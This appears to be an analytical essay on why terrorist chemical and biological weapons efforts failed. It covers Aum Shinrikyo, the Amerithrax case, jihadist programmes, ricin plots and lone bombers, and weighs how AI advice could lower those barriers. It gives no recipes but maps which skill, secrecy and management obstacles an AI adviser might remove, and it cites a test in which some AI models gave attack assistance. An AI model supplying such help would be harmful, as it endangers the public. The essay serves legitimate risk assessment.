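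Yuki and colleagues thought most of their sources were honest but warned of errors and gaps in memory. In a second edition, published in 2012, they corrected their own account, concluding that the sect's large chemical factory had never reached production. Members facing execution had reason to play down their own part, and could easily blame Murai, who was dead, or Endo, who was not present. Several of them can no longer be questioned, because Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in July 2018. Mori's *The Aum Shinrikyō Executions and a Society in Denial* describes interviews with six of the 12, including Tomomasa Nakagawa and Kiyohide Hayakawa, who had both been sources for the CNAS study.

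Accounts by outsiders need caution too. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (Leitenberg, 1999) describes the literature on the subject as misinformation that one author after another repeated.

The testimony is most reliable about what many members saw firsthand, such as how Asahara treated people who disappointed him. It is much less reliable about why the biological agents had no effect, because the members may never have known.

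### Why the results differed

Masami Tsuchiya, who made the sarin, was a trained chemist. In the biological programme, Endo had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but both of the sect's main biological projects depended on bacteria, so he was a novice at that work despite his doctoral studies.

CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports a second explanation, which Danzig gave when he presented the study. Growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", he said, whereas in chemistry "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". Bleek agrees that tacit knowledge mattered more in the biological work. The study's rule of thumb, quoted in Fox News' *Study*, is that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. Aum took far longer than weeks to produce a chemical weapon that killed anyone, so these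 figures describe people who already have the necessary skills.

Aum's case alone is not enough to separate these two explanations, because the sect gave the harder task to the less suitable person. An experienced bacteriologist might have succeeded where Endo failed, or might also have failed for lack of colleagues.

Endo's appointment was a management decision. Yuki and colleagues found that he owed his rank more to devotion and fundraising than to expertise, and that the trained chemist had little power. According to Zanders, the sect also chose lower-level staff for their dedication and left relatively unskilled members to run its installations, and accidents and leaks followed.

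Secrecy made these mistakes harder to correct. A government can hire a specialist for a few months to solve a problem, but Aum, as Zanders observes, had to recruit the specialist and convince him that its cause was just. Yuki and colleagues found that secrecy cut the sect off from outside skills and second opinions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sees the same effects in Aum as in secret state programmes. The Islamic State could run its chemical programme with less concealment because it held territory.

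Asahara also divided the sect's people and money among an unusually large number of projects. Members looked for uranium in Australia, studied Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine, and took an interest in laser weapons and plasma guns. They set up a production line for Kalashnikov rifles, although they could probably have bought rifles in Russia. Bleek attributes much of this to a short attention span. Zanders thinks it followed from the sect's aims, because chemical and biological weapons could not bring down a government by themselves and using them alone would provoke an overwhelming response.

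Bad news often failed to reach Asahara, who punished disobedience, sometimes with torture. CNAS reports that senior members exaggerated their progress to win his favour. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) describes an atmosphere of paranoia and fantasy that was poorly suited to scientific judgement. Researchers were also short of food and sleep, and regularly took LSD. Under those conditions, a scientist who suspected that the product was harmless took a risk by saying so, which may be why the sect released it repeatedly.

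The sect was nearly always in a hurry. Asahara demanded immediate attacks, while fear of the police repeatedly led the sect to shelve its work. The study calls law enforcement "remarkably lax", but even occasional police action had a large effect because members overestimated how much the police knew.

### Two opposed lessons

Rosenau concluded that mass-casualty bioterrorism is probably much harder than many officials and commentators had suggested. Aum had more money and scientists than almost any other group could expect to gather, and the police tolerated it for years, yet its biological weapons had no effect. According to Bleek, Asahara himself decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

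Danzig and his team drew a more worrying conclusion, that the sect blundered constantly but never gave up, and eventually found a weapon that killed. Danzig compared such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty and one is loaded. Nakagawa believed the sect would have achieved mass production with a few more years. Zanders, who is otherwise sceptical about the threat, thinks Aum would probably have solved its technical problems if it had concentrated on chemical and biological weapons.

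The two lessons are partly compatible, since one concerns the chance that a single attempt succeeds and the other concerns the number of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance, 35 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. But more attempts improve the odds only if they differ, because a group that repeats an error without noticing it gains nothing.

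The evidence that Aum learned from experience is uneven. Its chemical programme improved, from an attack that harmed the attackers to two that killed other people. Its biological programme had no measurable success in 1990 or 1993, despite a change of agent and three years between the attempts. Yuki and colleagues are right that persistence led to success for Aum, but that success came in the chemical programme, where the sect had a trained specialist and results were easier to see.

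Nakagawa's forecast is hard to believe as it stands. He knew the programme from the inside, but participants often believe they were close to success, and members of this sect had strong incentives to say so. The sect would also have had more time only if the police had tolerated it for longer. Zanders's claim depends on the sect being more focused than, by his own account, its aims allowed.

Aum most plausibly lacked a better specialist, because Endo's training so clearly did not suit his work. But a better specialist would still have worked in secrecy and under the same leader. Tsuchiya's position shows that expertise brought little influence in Aum.

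### What advice could have remedied

Advice would have helped Endo most where he lacked knowledge. A well-informed consultant could have explained much of what his training had left out and told him which signs of failure to take seriously. But knowing what competent work looks like would not have given him practical skill, and because Bleek describes a series of obstacles, the consultant would have had to be right about nearly all of them.

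Advice from an AI model could also have reduced the effect of secrecy. Zanders's point about specialists assumes that expertise comes from a person whom the group must find, persuade and trust. A group would not have to recruit an AI model in this way, although the model may refuse to help. For a wealthy group with no one to consult, a second opinion on demand could be more useful than any particular fact.

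The sect's other problems would have been harder for outsiders to fix. Asahara chose loyal people over able ones, started new projects before finishing old ones and insisted on attacking immediately. Any competent manager could have identified these mistakes, but Asahara would have had to ask for the advice and accept it. He claimed prophetic authority, and Zanders attributes his urgency partly to the fact that several of his predictions were precise enough to be proved wrong.

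Honest advice from an outsider would not have solved the problem of bad news either, because the members who consulted the adviser would still have had reason to fear Asahara. Animal tests and a near-drowning had already given the sect evidence that its toxin was harmless, but it carried on. Another warning would have made a difference only if someone had dared to take it to Asahara and he had believed it.

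The same advice might therefore have helped the chemical programme more than the biological one. The chemists already had suitable training, the materials and a working product, and much of what they lacked was planning and operational experience. The biological programme had the wrong specialist, lacked practical skill and perhaps had no harmful agent at all. Advice would have had to make up for these problems in an organisation that punished people for reporting failure.

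## The anthrax letters of 2001

In 2001, someone in the United States mailed letters containing anthrax, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a government scientist who already had the skill and the material. If that is right, he had the competence and access long before the attack and lacked only the intent. Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, wanted a biological weapon for years and never made one that worked.

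### The letters and the investigation

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes two mailings. The first letters, postmarked 18 September 2001, went to the television presenter Tom Brokaw and the *New York Post*. The second pair, postmarked 9 October, went to US senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Another letter apparently reached American Media, a publisher in Florida, but investigators never found it.

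At least 22 people caught anthrax. The five who died were Robert Stevens, a photo editor at American Media; Thomas Morris and Joseph Curseen, who worked at a post office in Washington; Kathy Nguyen, a hospital employee in New York; and Ottilie Lundgren, a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut.

The death toll of five may be a poor measure of what the sender could have done. The sender told readers of the first letters to take penicillin and stated in the later ones that they contained anthrax, which suggests that the sender wanted fear or attention at least as much as deaths. The Department of Justice's theory of the motive also supports this interpretation. The department argued that Ivins's life's work was heading for failure unless something unexpected happened.

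The investigation lasted seven years and covered more than 1,000 possible suspects. The FBI's interest in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, became widely known in 2002. By 2007 genetic analysis had led investigators to a single flask at that laboratory, which Ivins had created and looked after. They cleared Hatfill because he had never had access to the rooms where it was kept, and then ruled out everyone with access except Ivins. Prosecutors were preparing to charge Ivins when he died by suicide in July 2008. He had denied involvement, according to The Washington Times (2011), and no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

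### How far the evidence supports the attribution

At the FBI's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the science in the case. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) gives the committee's main finding, that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Genetic similarities between the anthrax in the letters and the anthrax in the flask were consistent with the FBI's account, but the FBI had not ruled out other explanations. In *Opening Statement by Alice P. Gast for Review of the Scientific Approaches* (2011), the committee's chair called the link "not as conclusive as stated" by the Department of Justice.

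The committee took no view on anyone's guilt, and it did not examine the police evidence or any classified material. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), a review by Congress's auditors, found further weaknesses in the genetic testing, including a failure to measure uncertainty, and also took no position on the FBI's conclusion. PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* quotes the FBI's response that the scientific results had never been its only grounds.

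The other grounds were largely circumstantial, including Ivins's unusual hours in the laboratory before each mailing and his attempts to shift blame onto colleagues. They also depended on ruling out everyone else. ProPublica's *Secret reports with security spotty many had access to anthrax* describes two official reviews from 2002 that found lax security at the laboratory and personnel lists full of errors, which gives reason to doubt how well anyone could rule others out. Bunn and Sagan (2017), in *How governments and companies can prevent the next insider attack*, write that Ivins "probably" carried out the attacks, which seems about as strong a claim as the public evidence supports.

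Gast said the committee also found it difficult to draw conclusions about the skills the sender needed. The Department of Justice had treated Ivins's expertise as part of the case against him. But if the letters do not reveal how much skill went into them, they cannot show that only a specialist could have sent them. The evidence that Ivins was skilled comes from his career. If the sender was another scientist at the same laboratory, the case would still be one of a person who had the skill and access before having a motive, but that would not be true of an outsider with stolen material.

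### Why intent was the scarce condition

Ivins joined the laboratory in 1980. According to the official account, he had the skill and access for years before the letters, so the change in his state of mind explains why the attack came in 2001.

Comparing Ivins with his colleagues also shows that almost no one with comparable training uses it to kill. According to ProPublica, the FBI ruled out as suspects as many as 419 other people who might have had access to the flask or to samples that Ivins had shared. If Ivins was guilty, about one in 420 people with possible access carried out an attack. That rate greatly overstates the danger from such scientists in general, because it is based on the one flask that investigators linked to an attack and leaves out all the laboratories where nothing happened.

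Perfect competence would only slightly increase the number of successful attacks by skilled insiders, as with the skilled and well-supplied plotters in the earlier table, but doubling the number of insiders who want to attack would double it.

### What holds skilled insiders back

Nobody has a good explanation for why the motive is so rare. The Department of Justice listed project failure and criticism among the reasons for Ivins's actions, but plenty of scientists experience one or the other and harm no one. A court-authorised panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, later studied his medical records. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the panel's members believed that a bioterrorist profile exists. Without one, employers must rely on cruder protections.

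Vetting is the most obvious of these, and it worked badly in this case. According to CBS News' *Panel*, the panel found that Ivins's psychiatric history would have disqualified him from the clearance he needed. He left that history off his annual medical forms, but he named a psychiatrist on other disclosure forms and signed waivers that would have opened his records. The investigators never interviewed the psychiatrist. The Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters.

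The panel assumed that Ivins was guilty and worked backwards, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. An article in The Hospitalist cautioned that his unpleasant traits might persuade readers of his guilt. Most people with a psychiatric history are not dangerous, so a rule strict enough to exclude every scientist who might carry out such an attack would also exclude many harmless ones. It would also give the rest a reason to hide their problems. Vetting can only find problems that already exist, and Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, point out that many dishonest insiders showed no sign of trouble until long after they were hired.

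Colleagues are better placed to notice a change. Ivins described his growing paranoia in an email to one of them, and even imagined a newspaper headline about a paranoid man working with anthrax. His co-workers attributed such behaviour to eccentricity. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the insiders had caused concern among supervisors or colleagues beforehand, but the organisations had done nothing. That figure leaves out employees who worried their colleagues just as much and never sabotaged anything, so it doesn't show that attacks are easy to foresee. Reporting can still help if it leads to support or a temporary loss of access, since neither depends on predicting who will attack.

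An insider also risks being traced. Few people have both the skill and the access, so investigators start with a short list, and a scientist who attacks with material from work is likely to be on it. But tracing the letters took six years, and an innocent man first came under public suspicion. Tracing could not have saved the five people who died, and the threat of it deters only attackers who expect to be caught and care if they are.

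Some of these protections are stronger now. The Army began tracking its stocks more closely in 2003, and ProPublica reports that laboratory staff with access to dangerous pathogens must have regular medical, mental-health and behavioural screening. Serious insider cases are so rare that nobody can measure how much difference such changes have made.

### How often trained people have used biological agents

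Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, a study for the National Defense University later extended to the end of 2000, confirmed 180 twentieth-century cases in which individuals or groups outside government used, possessed or threatened to use biological agents. The perpetrators had scientific or medical training in 23 cases, and 16 of those involved a physician or a microbiologist with a doctorate. In another 36 cases, the perpetrators apparently had no relevant expertise. Carus could not tell whether they had any in the remaining 121, which were mostly anthrax hoaxes by unidentified people.

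Carus found evidence that the untrained perpetrators had obtained an agent in only five or six of their 36 cases (the study gives both figures), and they used one only once. This fits the idea that lack of competence and lack of access hold back untrained people, though it cannot separate the two. At least some trained people succeeded. A Japanese physician and bacteriologist infected at least 66 people before police arrested him in 1966.

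Most of the trained perpetrators were not trying to kill on a large scale. Carus classes 17 of the 23 cases as crimes with personal motives such as revenge or money, and four as terrorism. In two murders, in 1910 and 1933, the person with the motive had no medical skill and recruited a doctor. Small groups likewise tended to have a single expert, whom the others directed or supported. Intent and competence often came from different people, and the plot depended on bringing those people together.

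These numbers are a poor guide to how dangerous scientists are. The count mixes real attacks with empty threats and ends before the anthrax letters. Carus also excluded health workers who poisoned patients with biological agents that have ordinary medical uses. Their access to drugs and trusting patients made their cases of little use for judging what a terrorist could do, and there seemed to be enough of these cases to distort the analysis. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of terrorism, but they are skilled insiders, so the count understates how often skilled insiders kill.

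### Why a technical education is not the same as relevant skill

Terrorists are often better educated than their neighbours, and many have technical degrees. In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, Gambetta and Hertog (2009) collected data on 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of the 196 who had been to university, 178 had a known field of study, and 78 of those (44%) had studied engineering. Engineers made up about 18% of male students in the countries concerned, so the odds that an educated militant was an engineer were about three and a half times the expected odds, though militants were a tiny share of all engineers.

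Gambetta and Hertog found no evidence for the obvious explanation that armed groups recruit engineers to build weapons. Groups seemed to care more about whether they could trust a recruit, and needed only a few bomb-makers. Groups with more engineers were also not clearly more destructive. The Irish Republican Army and the Tamil Tigers drew most of their members from people with little education. This comparison is the weakest part of the argument because it uses only a few examples and does not control for money, territory or years of practice.

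Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog's later work on the roles of individual militants is more persuasive. In an interview with Good Authority about their book *Engineers of Jihad*, they said that engineers were no more likely than other graduates to do technical jobs such as bomb-making. Only 15% of the engineers whose role they could identify made bombs. They doubted that an engineering degree would make someone better at making bombs than a former soldier or a car mechanic.

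They attribute the pattern instead to frustrated ambition and to personality traits, such as a strong need for order and certainty. The Saudi case supports the frustrated ambition explanation, because engineers there had good job prospects and were not over-represented among militants. On this reading, the finding about engineers concerns who forms the intent to attack. It gives no reason to think that a militant with an engineering degree is competent to make a chemical or biological weapon. Even Aum's scientists, whose fields were much more relevant, did not all have the training their work required.

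### What AI help would add

A specialist who attacks within his own field would gain little from a chatbot, and on the official account Ivins did not need one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that disturbed and unskilled individuals "might have stood to benefit the most" from AI (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). They have the motive that specialists nearly always lack. AI could also supply the knowledge that the recruited doctors provided in Carus's cases, but not their access.

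The counter-argument is that specialists are novices in most other fields, and AI could help them work in those fields. People with some scientific training may get more out of a model than beginners do, so help that would be useless to a layman might be enough for someone from a neighbouring discipline.

But a specialist who leaves his own field usually loses his privileged access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten insiders decide to attack. In their own field, each has a 0.9 chance of access and a 0.9 chance of competent execution. In an unfamiliar field, those chances are 0.1 and 0.2. Ignoring detection, we would expect about eight successes in their own field and 0.2 in the unfamiliar one. If AI doubled their competence in the unfamiliar field, the expected number of successes there would rise to only 0.4.

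The gain would be larger for someone whose job gives access to several fields but who has mastered only one. It would also matter more if the unfamiliar method could kill far more people, since a small increase in the chance of a very deadly attack can outweigh a larger increase in the chance of a minor one. In either case, the specialist must first want to attack, and AI help with technical work does not make that more common.

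## Al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and the ricin plots

The scientists at Fort Detrick had the skill for a biological attack but almost never wanted to carry one out. That desire has been far more common among jihadists. Al-Qaeda ran a small weapons programme under Taliban protection, the Islamic State governed cities, and supporters in Europe and India, acting alone or in small cells, tried to obtain poisons. Yet their chemical and biological weapons killed very few people. Lack of skill could explain this, but so could air strikes, arrests or a preference for guns and bombs.

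### The record since 1990

The most detailed count comes from START's Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN) database, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents from plots to actual use. It leaves out incidents with criminal or personal motives, as War on the Rocks noted before the database's release. Binder and Ackerman (2019), in *Pick Your POICN*, counted 517 events between 1990 and 2017. Binder (2025), in *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*, describes an updated version with 593 events up to 2024.

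Only 284 of the 593 were attacks or attempted attacks. In the rest, the plotters gave up or the authorities stopped them first. The agent itself is known to have killed people in 65 of the 284, or 23% (Binder gives 31.3%, which does not match the counts). Over 35 years the agents killed at least 546 people and injured at least 5,845. Counts of everyone who died in these incidents are higher, reaching 980 by 2020, probably because they include people killed by explosions. Only 19 of the 980 died in incidents involving a biological agent.

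| Motive | Events | Attacks or attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 | 35% |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 | 44% |
| Cult | 44 | 27 | 61% |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 | 100% |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 | 9% |

Binder labels the last column "success", but it shows only how many events got as far as an attempt. Islamist plots rank low partly because police and soldiers pursued the plotters hard. The anti-abortion campaigners rank highest, although they mostly used foul-smelling chemicals to close clinics and were not trying to kill large numbers of people.

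Chemical and biological attacks are very rare compared with other terrorism. Ouvry, a maker of protective equipment, found 344 chemical and 36 biological cases among 201,183 events over 49 years in the Global Terrorism Database, or about one event in 530. Explosives accounted for nearly half of all events. The database leaves out foiled plots, so it cannot show how many people wanted chemical or biological weapons but never got to use them.

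POICN records 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, at least 12 of which led to a conventional plot. In one, a British couple considered ricin, a plant poison, and then turned to a bomb. This is direct evidence of the threat shifting described earlier, and Binder suspects that other successful conventional attackers also considered chemical or biological weapons first without anyone finding out.

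Binder concludes that the people in these cases generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because a companion database of 541 individuals lacks education data for 393 of them. Of the 148 whose education is known, 105 had at least some undergraduate study. Medicine, including pharmacology, was the most common field, and degrees in microbiology and chemical engineering were also common. The same database includes 12 individuals who each killed five or more people, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. So people with little training can kill with poison, but killing on the scale that the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" implies is harder, and well-resourced groups have also failed to do it.

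### Al-Qaeda's programme in Afghanistan

Al-Qaeda's leaders began a chemical and biological weapons programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, a tiny sum for an organisation that was also preparing the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been reading Western books and journals about these weapons. He wrote to a colleague that the group had noticed them only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Zawahiri believed these claims, unlike Asahara, who had dismissed similar American warnings as a trick.

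Al-Zawahiri also wrote that finding a specialist would be the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way" forward. Few documents from any armed group show so plainly that its leaders thought they lacked competence. The first specialist, the Pakistani microbiologist Rauf Ahmed, travelled in Europe looking for a dangerous strain of anthrax, failed to get one and complained about money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Ahmed's successor, Yazid Sufaat, was a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps with a bachelor's degree. Sufaat worked in Kandahar until the American invasion in October 2001 forced him to leave. He then tried to restart the programme in Indonesia. The scientist he approached there refused to help, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December.

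Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that Ahmed and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion disrupted their work. Harmouch, who heads a security consultancy, argues that al-Qaeda had both the intent and the technical capability for a major attack on the United States, and that American pressure prevented one. The argument is strong for the years after 2001, when the group lost its laboratory, several of its leaders and its sanctuary. It is weaker for the period before the invasion, because Ahmed's own letters reported that he had failed to get a dangerous strain. Sufaat did tell al-Qaeda's leaders that his work was going well, but that is weak evidence, since Aum's scientists told Asahara the same thing.

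The available evidence suggests that a lack of access stopped Ahmed, and that the invasion stopped Sufaat before his ability became clear. The programme was less than two and a half years old. Aum spent longer and far more money on its biological weapons and failed, so al-Qaeda would probably have needed much more time even without interference. This judgement rests on a single comparison, and Sufaat never made an attempt that would test it.

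*Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, by Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's work on the subject, gives a timeline of the group's efforts. Mowatt-Larssen thought al-Qaeda more capable than most people believed. According to Deccan Herald, he argued in 2010 that its leaders could easily have carried out small attacks with such weapons but were holding out for something much larger. If so, al-Qaeda may have had the skill for a small attack but not for the large one it intended. Skill may therefore still have limited the group, though not in the way it limits a beginner.

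Harmouch warns that the old conditions are returning. The United Nations reported up to eight new al-Qaeda training camps in Afghanistan in 2024, and American officials admit that they can see less there than when they had troops in the country. Senior al-Qaeda figures have also published books that call for these weapons. In one, the late Abu Muhammad al-Masri urged jihadists to fund weapons research and send talented young supporters to elite universities. This plan to gain expertise fits poorly with the claim that the group already had the technical capability. In another, Saif al-Adel, the group's de facto leader, stressed possessing the weapons as a deterrent and made their use depend on what the enemy did, so the group may want to own them without having firmly decided to use them.

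### The Islamic State's chemical weapons

The Islamic State's limited results suggest that sanctuary and money are not enough. At its height the group had about 30,000 fighters, taxed a population larger than New York City's and held Mosul, which had laboratories and industrial chemicals. It attracted some 40,000 foreign recruits. Several of its specialists had reportedly worked on Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons, although probably in junior positions.

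With these advantages, the Islamic State became only the second non-state group, after Aum, to make a chemical warfare agent in useful quantities. It made mustard agent and fired it at opposing forces, and also used industrial chemicals, mainly chlorine. Estimates range from about 37 to 76 attacks, because many reports are unconfirmed and come from local news and social media. Very few people died. The better-supported reports of mustard attacks total one death, of a child, and 39 probable injuries. There is no public evidence that the group ever made a nerve agent.

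Air strikes and raids damaged the programme. A strike killed one of its engineers in January 2015, and in February 2016 American special forces captured a leading figure, whose interrogation led to further strikes. The attacks continued for more than a year after his capture, peaking at eight in April 2016, and stopped when the group was losing Mosul in the summer of 2017. Military pressure and the loss of territory explain why the attacks ended, but not fully why the weapons were so ineffective, because the first mustard attacks in 2015 were already weak, months before the capture that gave the coalition its best information. The war may still have caused some of this weakness, since the chemists had to work in makeshift laboratories hidden among houses.

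The death toll also depends on what the attackers wanted. The Islamic State used its chemicals mostly on the battlefield, where delaying and frightening soldiers can be worth more than killing them. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, provides clearer evidence of a lack of skill, because it had both the intent and the material. It carried out about 20 chlorine bombings between October 2006 and June 2007, many of them against civilians in markets and residential areas. A CIA officer who led the operation against the bombers said that the explosions, not the chlorine, were killing people. The campaign ended after American forces killed or captured many of those involved and chlorine became harder to get, so access and detection also became limits.

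Skill alone does not explain who uses chemical weapons. Chapman (2017), in *Islamic State and Al-Nusra*, compared the Islamic State with a rival jihadist group in Syria. Both could carry out basic chemical attacks and had the same religious and retaliatory justifications for them, but their patterns of use differed. Lucey (2021), in *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors*, a master's thesis comparing the Islamic State with Aum, found that a safe haven or the ability to change technical approach made a chemical weapons effort more likely. However, a safe haven improves access and concealment as well as competence, so the Islamic State's results cannot show how much each contributed.

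The Islamic State's leaders also seem not to have been very interested in chemical weapons. Researchers checked its magazines and weekly newsletter for the days after 16 chemical attacks and found no mention of the weapons, although the group boasted about even minor operations and was proud of its armed drones. By early 2017 those drones could force troops to take cover much as a chemical attack did, at lower cost and without scarce specialists. The leaders may have stayed silent because the chemical programme disappointed them, because they feared disgusting their supporters, or because the programme was a pet project of a few members. If disappointment was the reason, the weapons' poor performance partly caused the leaders' lack of interest.

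The group rarely extended this work beyond Iraq and Syria. The main known exception is a 2017 plot in Sydney. An Islamic State member in Syria directed it through online messages, and police stopped it.

### Three ricin plots

Ricin has been the most popular biological agent among extremists, featuring in 51 of the 123 biological events that POICN recorded up to 2020. It comes from castor beans, which are widely available, so getting the raw material is not the obstacle. Yet terrorists have almost never used it successfully as a weapon. The best-known ricin killing, that of the Bulgarian defector Georgi Markov in London in 1978, was almost certainly the work of an Eastern Bloc intelligence service.

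In 2003, British police investigated Kamel Bourgass, an Algerian who had trained with al-Qaeda. Harmouch describes a "toxin lab" intended for mass poisoning, but lists only recipes and castor beans, not finished ricin. In 2018, German police in Cologne arrested a Tunisian supporter of the Islamic State who had been trying to make ricin. In 2025, Indian police in Gujarat arrested a doctor who had links to the Islamic State's Afghan branch and was carrying castor bean material.

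Police stopped all three men before they used ricin against anyone, so these cases do not show a lack of skill. Given ricin's poor record, all three would probably have failed anyway.

The Gujarat suspect does not fit the stereotype of the untrained fanatic well, but as with Endo in Aum, his education may not have covered the work his weapon required.

A small cell or lone actor also has fewer ways to recover from failure than the Islamic State had. The Islamic State could attack dozens of times with weak weapons and keep using the ones that proved useful. A plotter in a European city may get only one attempt, and practising for it gives the police more chances to notice. Advice that prevented errors could help such a person more than it would help an army. But it would not remove the purchases, conversations and online activity that lead to arrests, and it might add to them.

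### High barriers or better options

One reading of this record, from September 2026, is that terrorists failed because the barriers were so high, and that AI and synthetic biology may now lower them. On this reading, Aum and the Islamic State should have succeeded, since Aum had scientists and money and the Islamic State had territory and taxes as well, yet neither built a weapon that killed on a very large scale. Many terrorists are educated enough to use new tools. In June 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI warned that some AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 AI models and reported that a third gave "real assistance" towards a mass-casualty attack.

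This reading includes an admission that earlier alarms were badly wrong. Fear that Iraq would give terrorists weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the 2003 invasion, but Iraq turned out to have none. Today's warnings come from the people who build the technology, who are better informed but have commercial reasons to describe their products as powerful. A more serious weakness is that "barriers" covers several different obstacles. AI advice might have replaced some of the expertise al-Zawahiri was looking for in 1999, but it could not have supplied the strain that Ahmed failed to get, protected the laboratory in Kandahar or held Mosul. Answers to questions about laboratory work also provide only knowledge, which may not translate into practical skill in the laboratory.

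Sceptics argue that most terrorists never wanted these weapons much, because they had better ones. Terrorists tend to choose tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 by hijacking aircraft, while its biological programme had produced nothing. On this view, the small budget in Afghanistan and the Islamic State's silence about its chemical attacks reflect sensible priorities, and an AI model that made such weapons somewhat easier to develop would change little.

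The two explanations overlap, because groups judge a weapon partly by how hard it is to use. Lucey describes the terrorism scholar James Forest's argument that technical difficulty, cost and the number of experts required all influence whether a group invests in such a weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group expects a bombing to have a 60% chance of killing 50 people and a chemical attack to have a 4% chance of killing 500. The bombing averages 30 deaths and the chemical attack 20, so the group chooses the bombing and seems to have no interest in chemicals. If AI help doubled the chemical attack's chance of success to 8%, its average would rise to 40 and the group might change its mind. If the chance had started at 1%, doubling it would raise the average only to 10, and the group would still choose the bombing.

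The Islamic State's history suggests that interest in chemical weapons grows with opportunity, but only up to a point. Jihadists in Iraq had experimented with them for years but produced mustard agent only after they held Mosul. Even with a working programme, the group used chemical weapons mainly to harass soldiers, and armed drones later gave it a cheaper way to do that. I think most of the restraint among large organisations comes from having better ways to kill. The high barriers matter more for the few people, such as Asahara, who are set on using poison or disease, and lowering those barriers would be more dangerous in their case.

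## Lone attackers with bombs, guns and vehicles

Few people who set out alone to kill strangers try poison or disease. Most use guns, knives, vehicles or homemade bombs, and only the bombers have to build their own weapon. In the databases, bombs fail much more often than guns, but that could be partly because bombers and gunmen are different kinds of people. Attackers who tried both a bomb and an easier weapon on the same day allow a better comparison, because their intent was the same for both.

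### Attackers who used two methods at once

On 20 April 1999, two students, Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, attacked Columbine High School in Colorado. HSDL's *Columbine High School Massacre*, a summary from an American homeland security library, quotes the FBI's description of the original plan as "a bombing on a massive scale", though people remember the attack as a school shooting. The Los Angeles Times' *Sheriff Releases Report on Columbine Shootings* (2000) reports that the pair left bombs in the cafeteria and meant to stay outside and shoot people as they fled, but the bombs did not explode. They then started shooting outside and went in, killing 13 people in all. Thirty of their 95 devices exploded inside the school, but none killed anyone.

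The sheriff's report estimated that two working bombs could have killed all 488 people in the cafeteria. Westword, a Denver newspaper, called the attackers amateurs who might have killed more people than the Oklahoma City bomber. Both estimates are upper limits, because even a large bomb rarely kills everyone in a room. Still, the cafeteria bombs meet the test for a competence limit, because the attackers had the materials, put the bombs where they wanted them, and nobody interfered.

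The New Orleans attack is harder to classify. On 1 January 2025, Shamsud-Din Jabbar drove a rented pickup truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street and then fired at police, who killed him. He had left two bombs in nearby streets. Michigan Public's *FBI says suspect in New Orleans attack twice visited the city* (2025) reports that neither exploded and that all 14 victims died of blunt force injuries, so the truck killed them.

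Joshua Jackson of the federal explosives agency gave two explanations for why Jabbar's bombs did not go off. He credited police with responding before Jabbar could detonate them (Fortune, *New Orleans attacker used Meta smart glasses to record street*, 2025), and he also offered inexperience as a possible cause (Reinstein, Katersky and Margolin, *Newly released images show IEDs New Orleans suspect attempted to detonate*, 2025). Only inexperience would be a failure of competence. ABC News' *New Orleans inches toward normalcy while mourning victims* reports that investigators found other devices to be nonfunctional, which makes inexperience more likely but does not prove it. Jabbar was an army veteran, but he had worked mainly in human resources and information technology.

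At Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025, two gunmen shot and killed 15 people and wounded 40 at a Hanukkah celebration. Police allege they were Sajid Akram, whom an officer shot dead, and his son Naveed. Before the shooting, the attackers threw several homemade bombs towards the crowd, but none exploded. Police later assessed the bombs as viable, so the failure might reflect poor execution or bad luck. More may emerge in court. CNA's *Alleged Bondi Beach gunman charged with 19 more offences over mass shooting* (2026) reported in June that Naveed Akram faced 78 charges, and SBS News' *Antisemitism royal commission to report later than planned* (2026) reported in September that the official inquiry into the attack had postponed its final report.

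Across the three attacks, guns and a truck killed 42 people and explosives killed nobody. Three cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and similar attacks in which the bomb worked might be missing from this comparison because they are remembered as bombings. The attackers may also have put different amounts of effort into the two methods. The bombs were the main plan at Columbine but seem to have been an addition to the truck in New Orleans.

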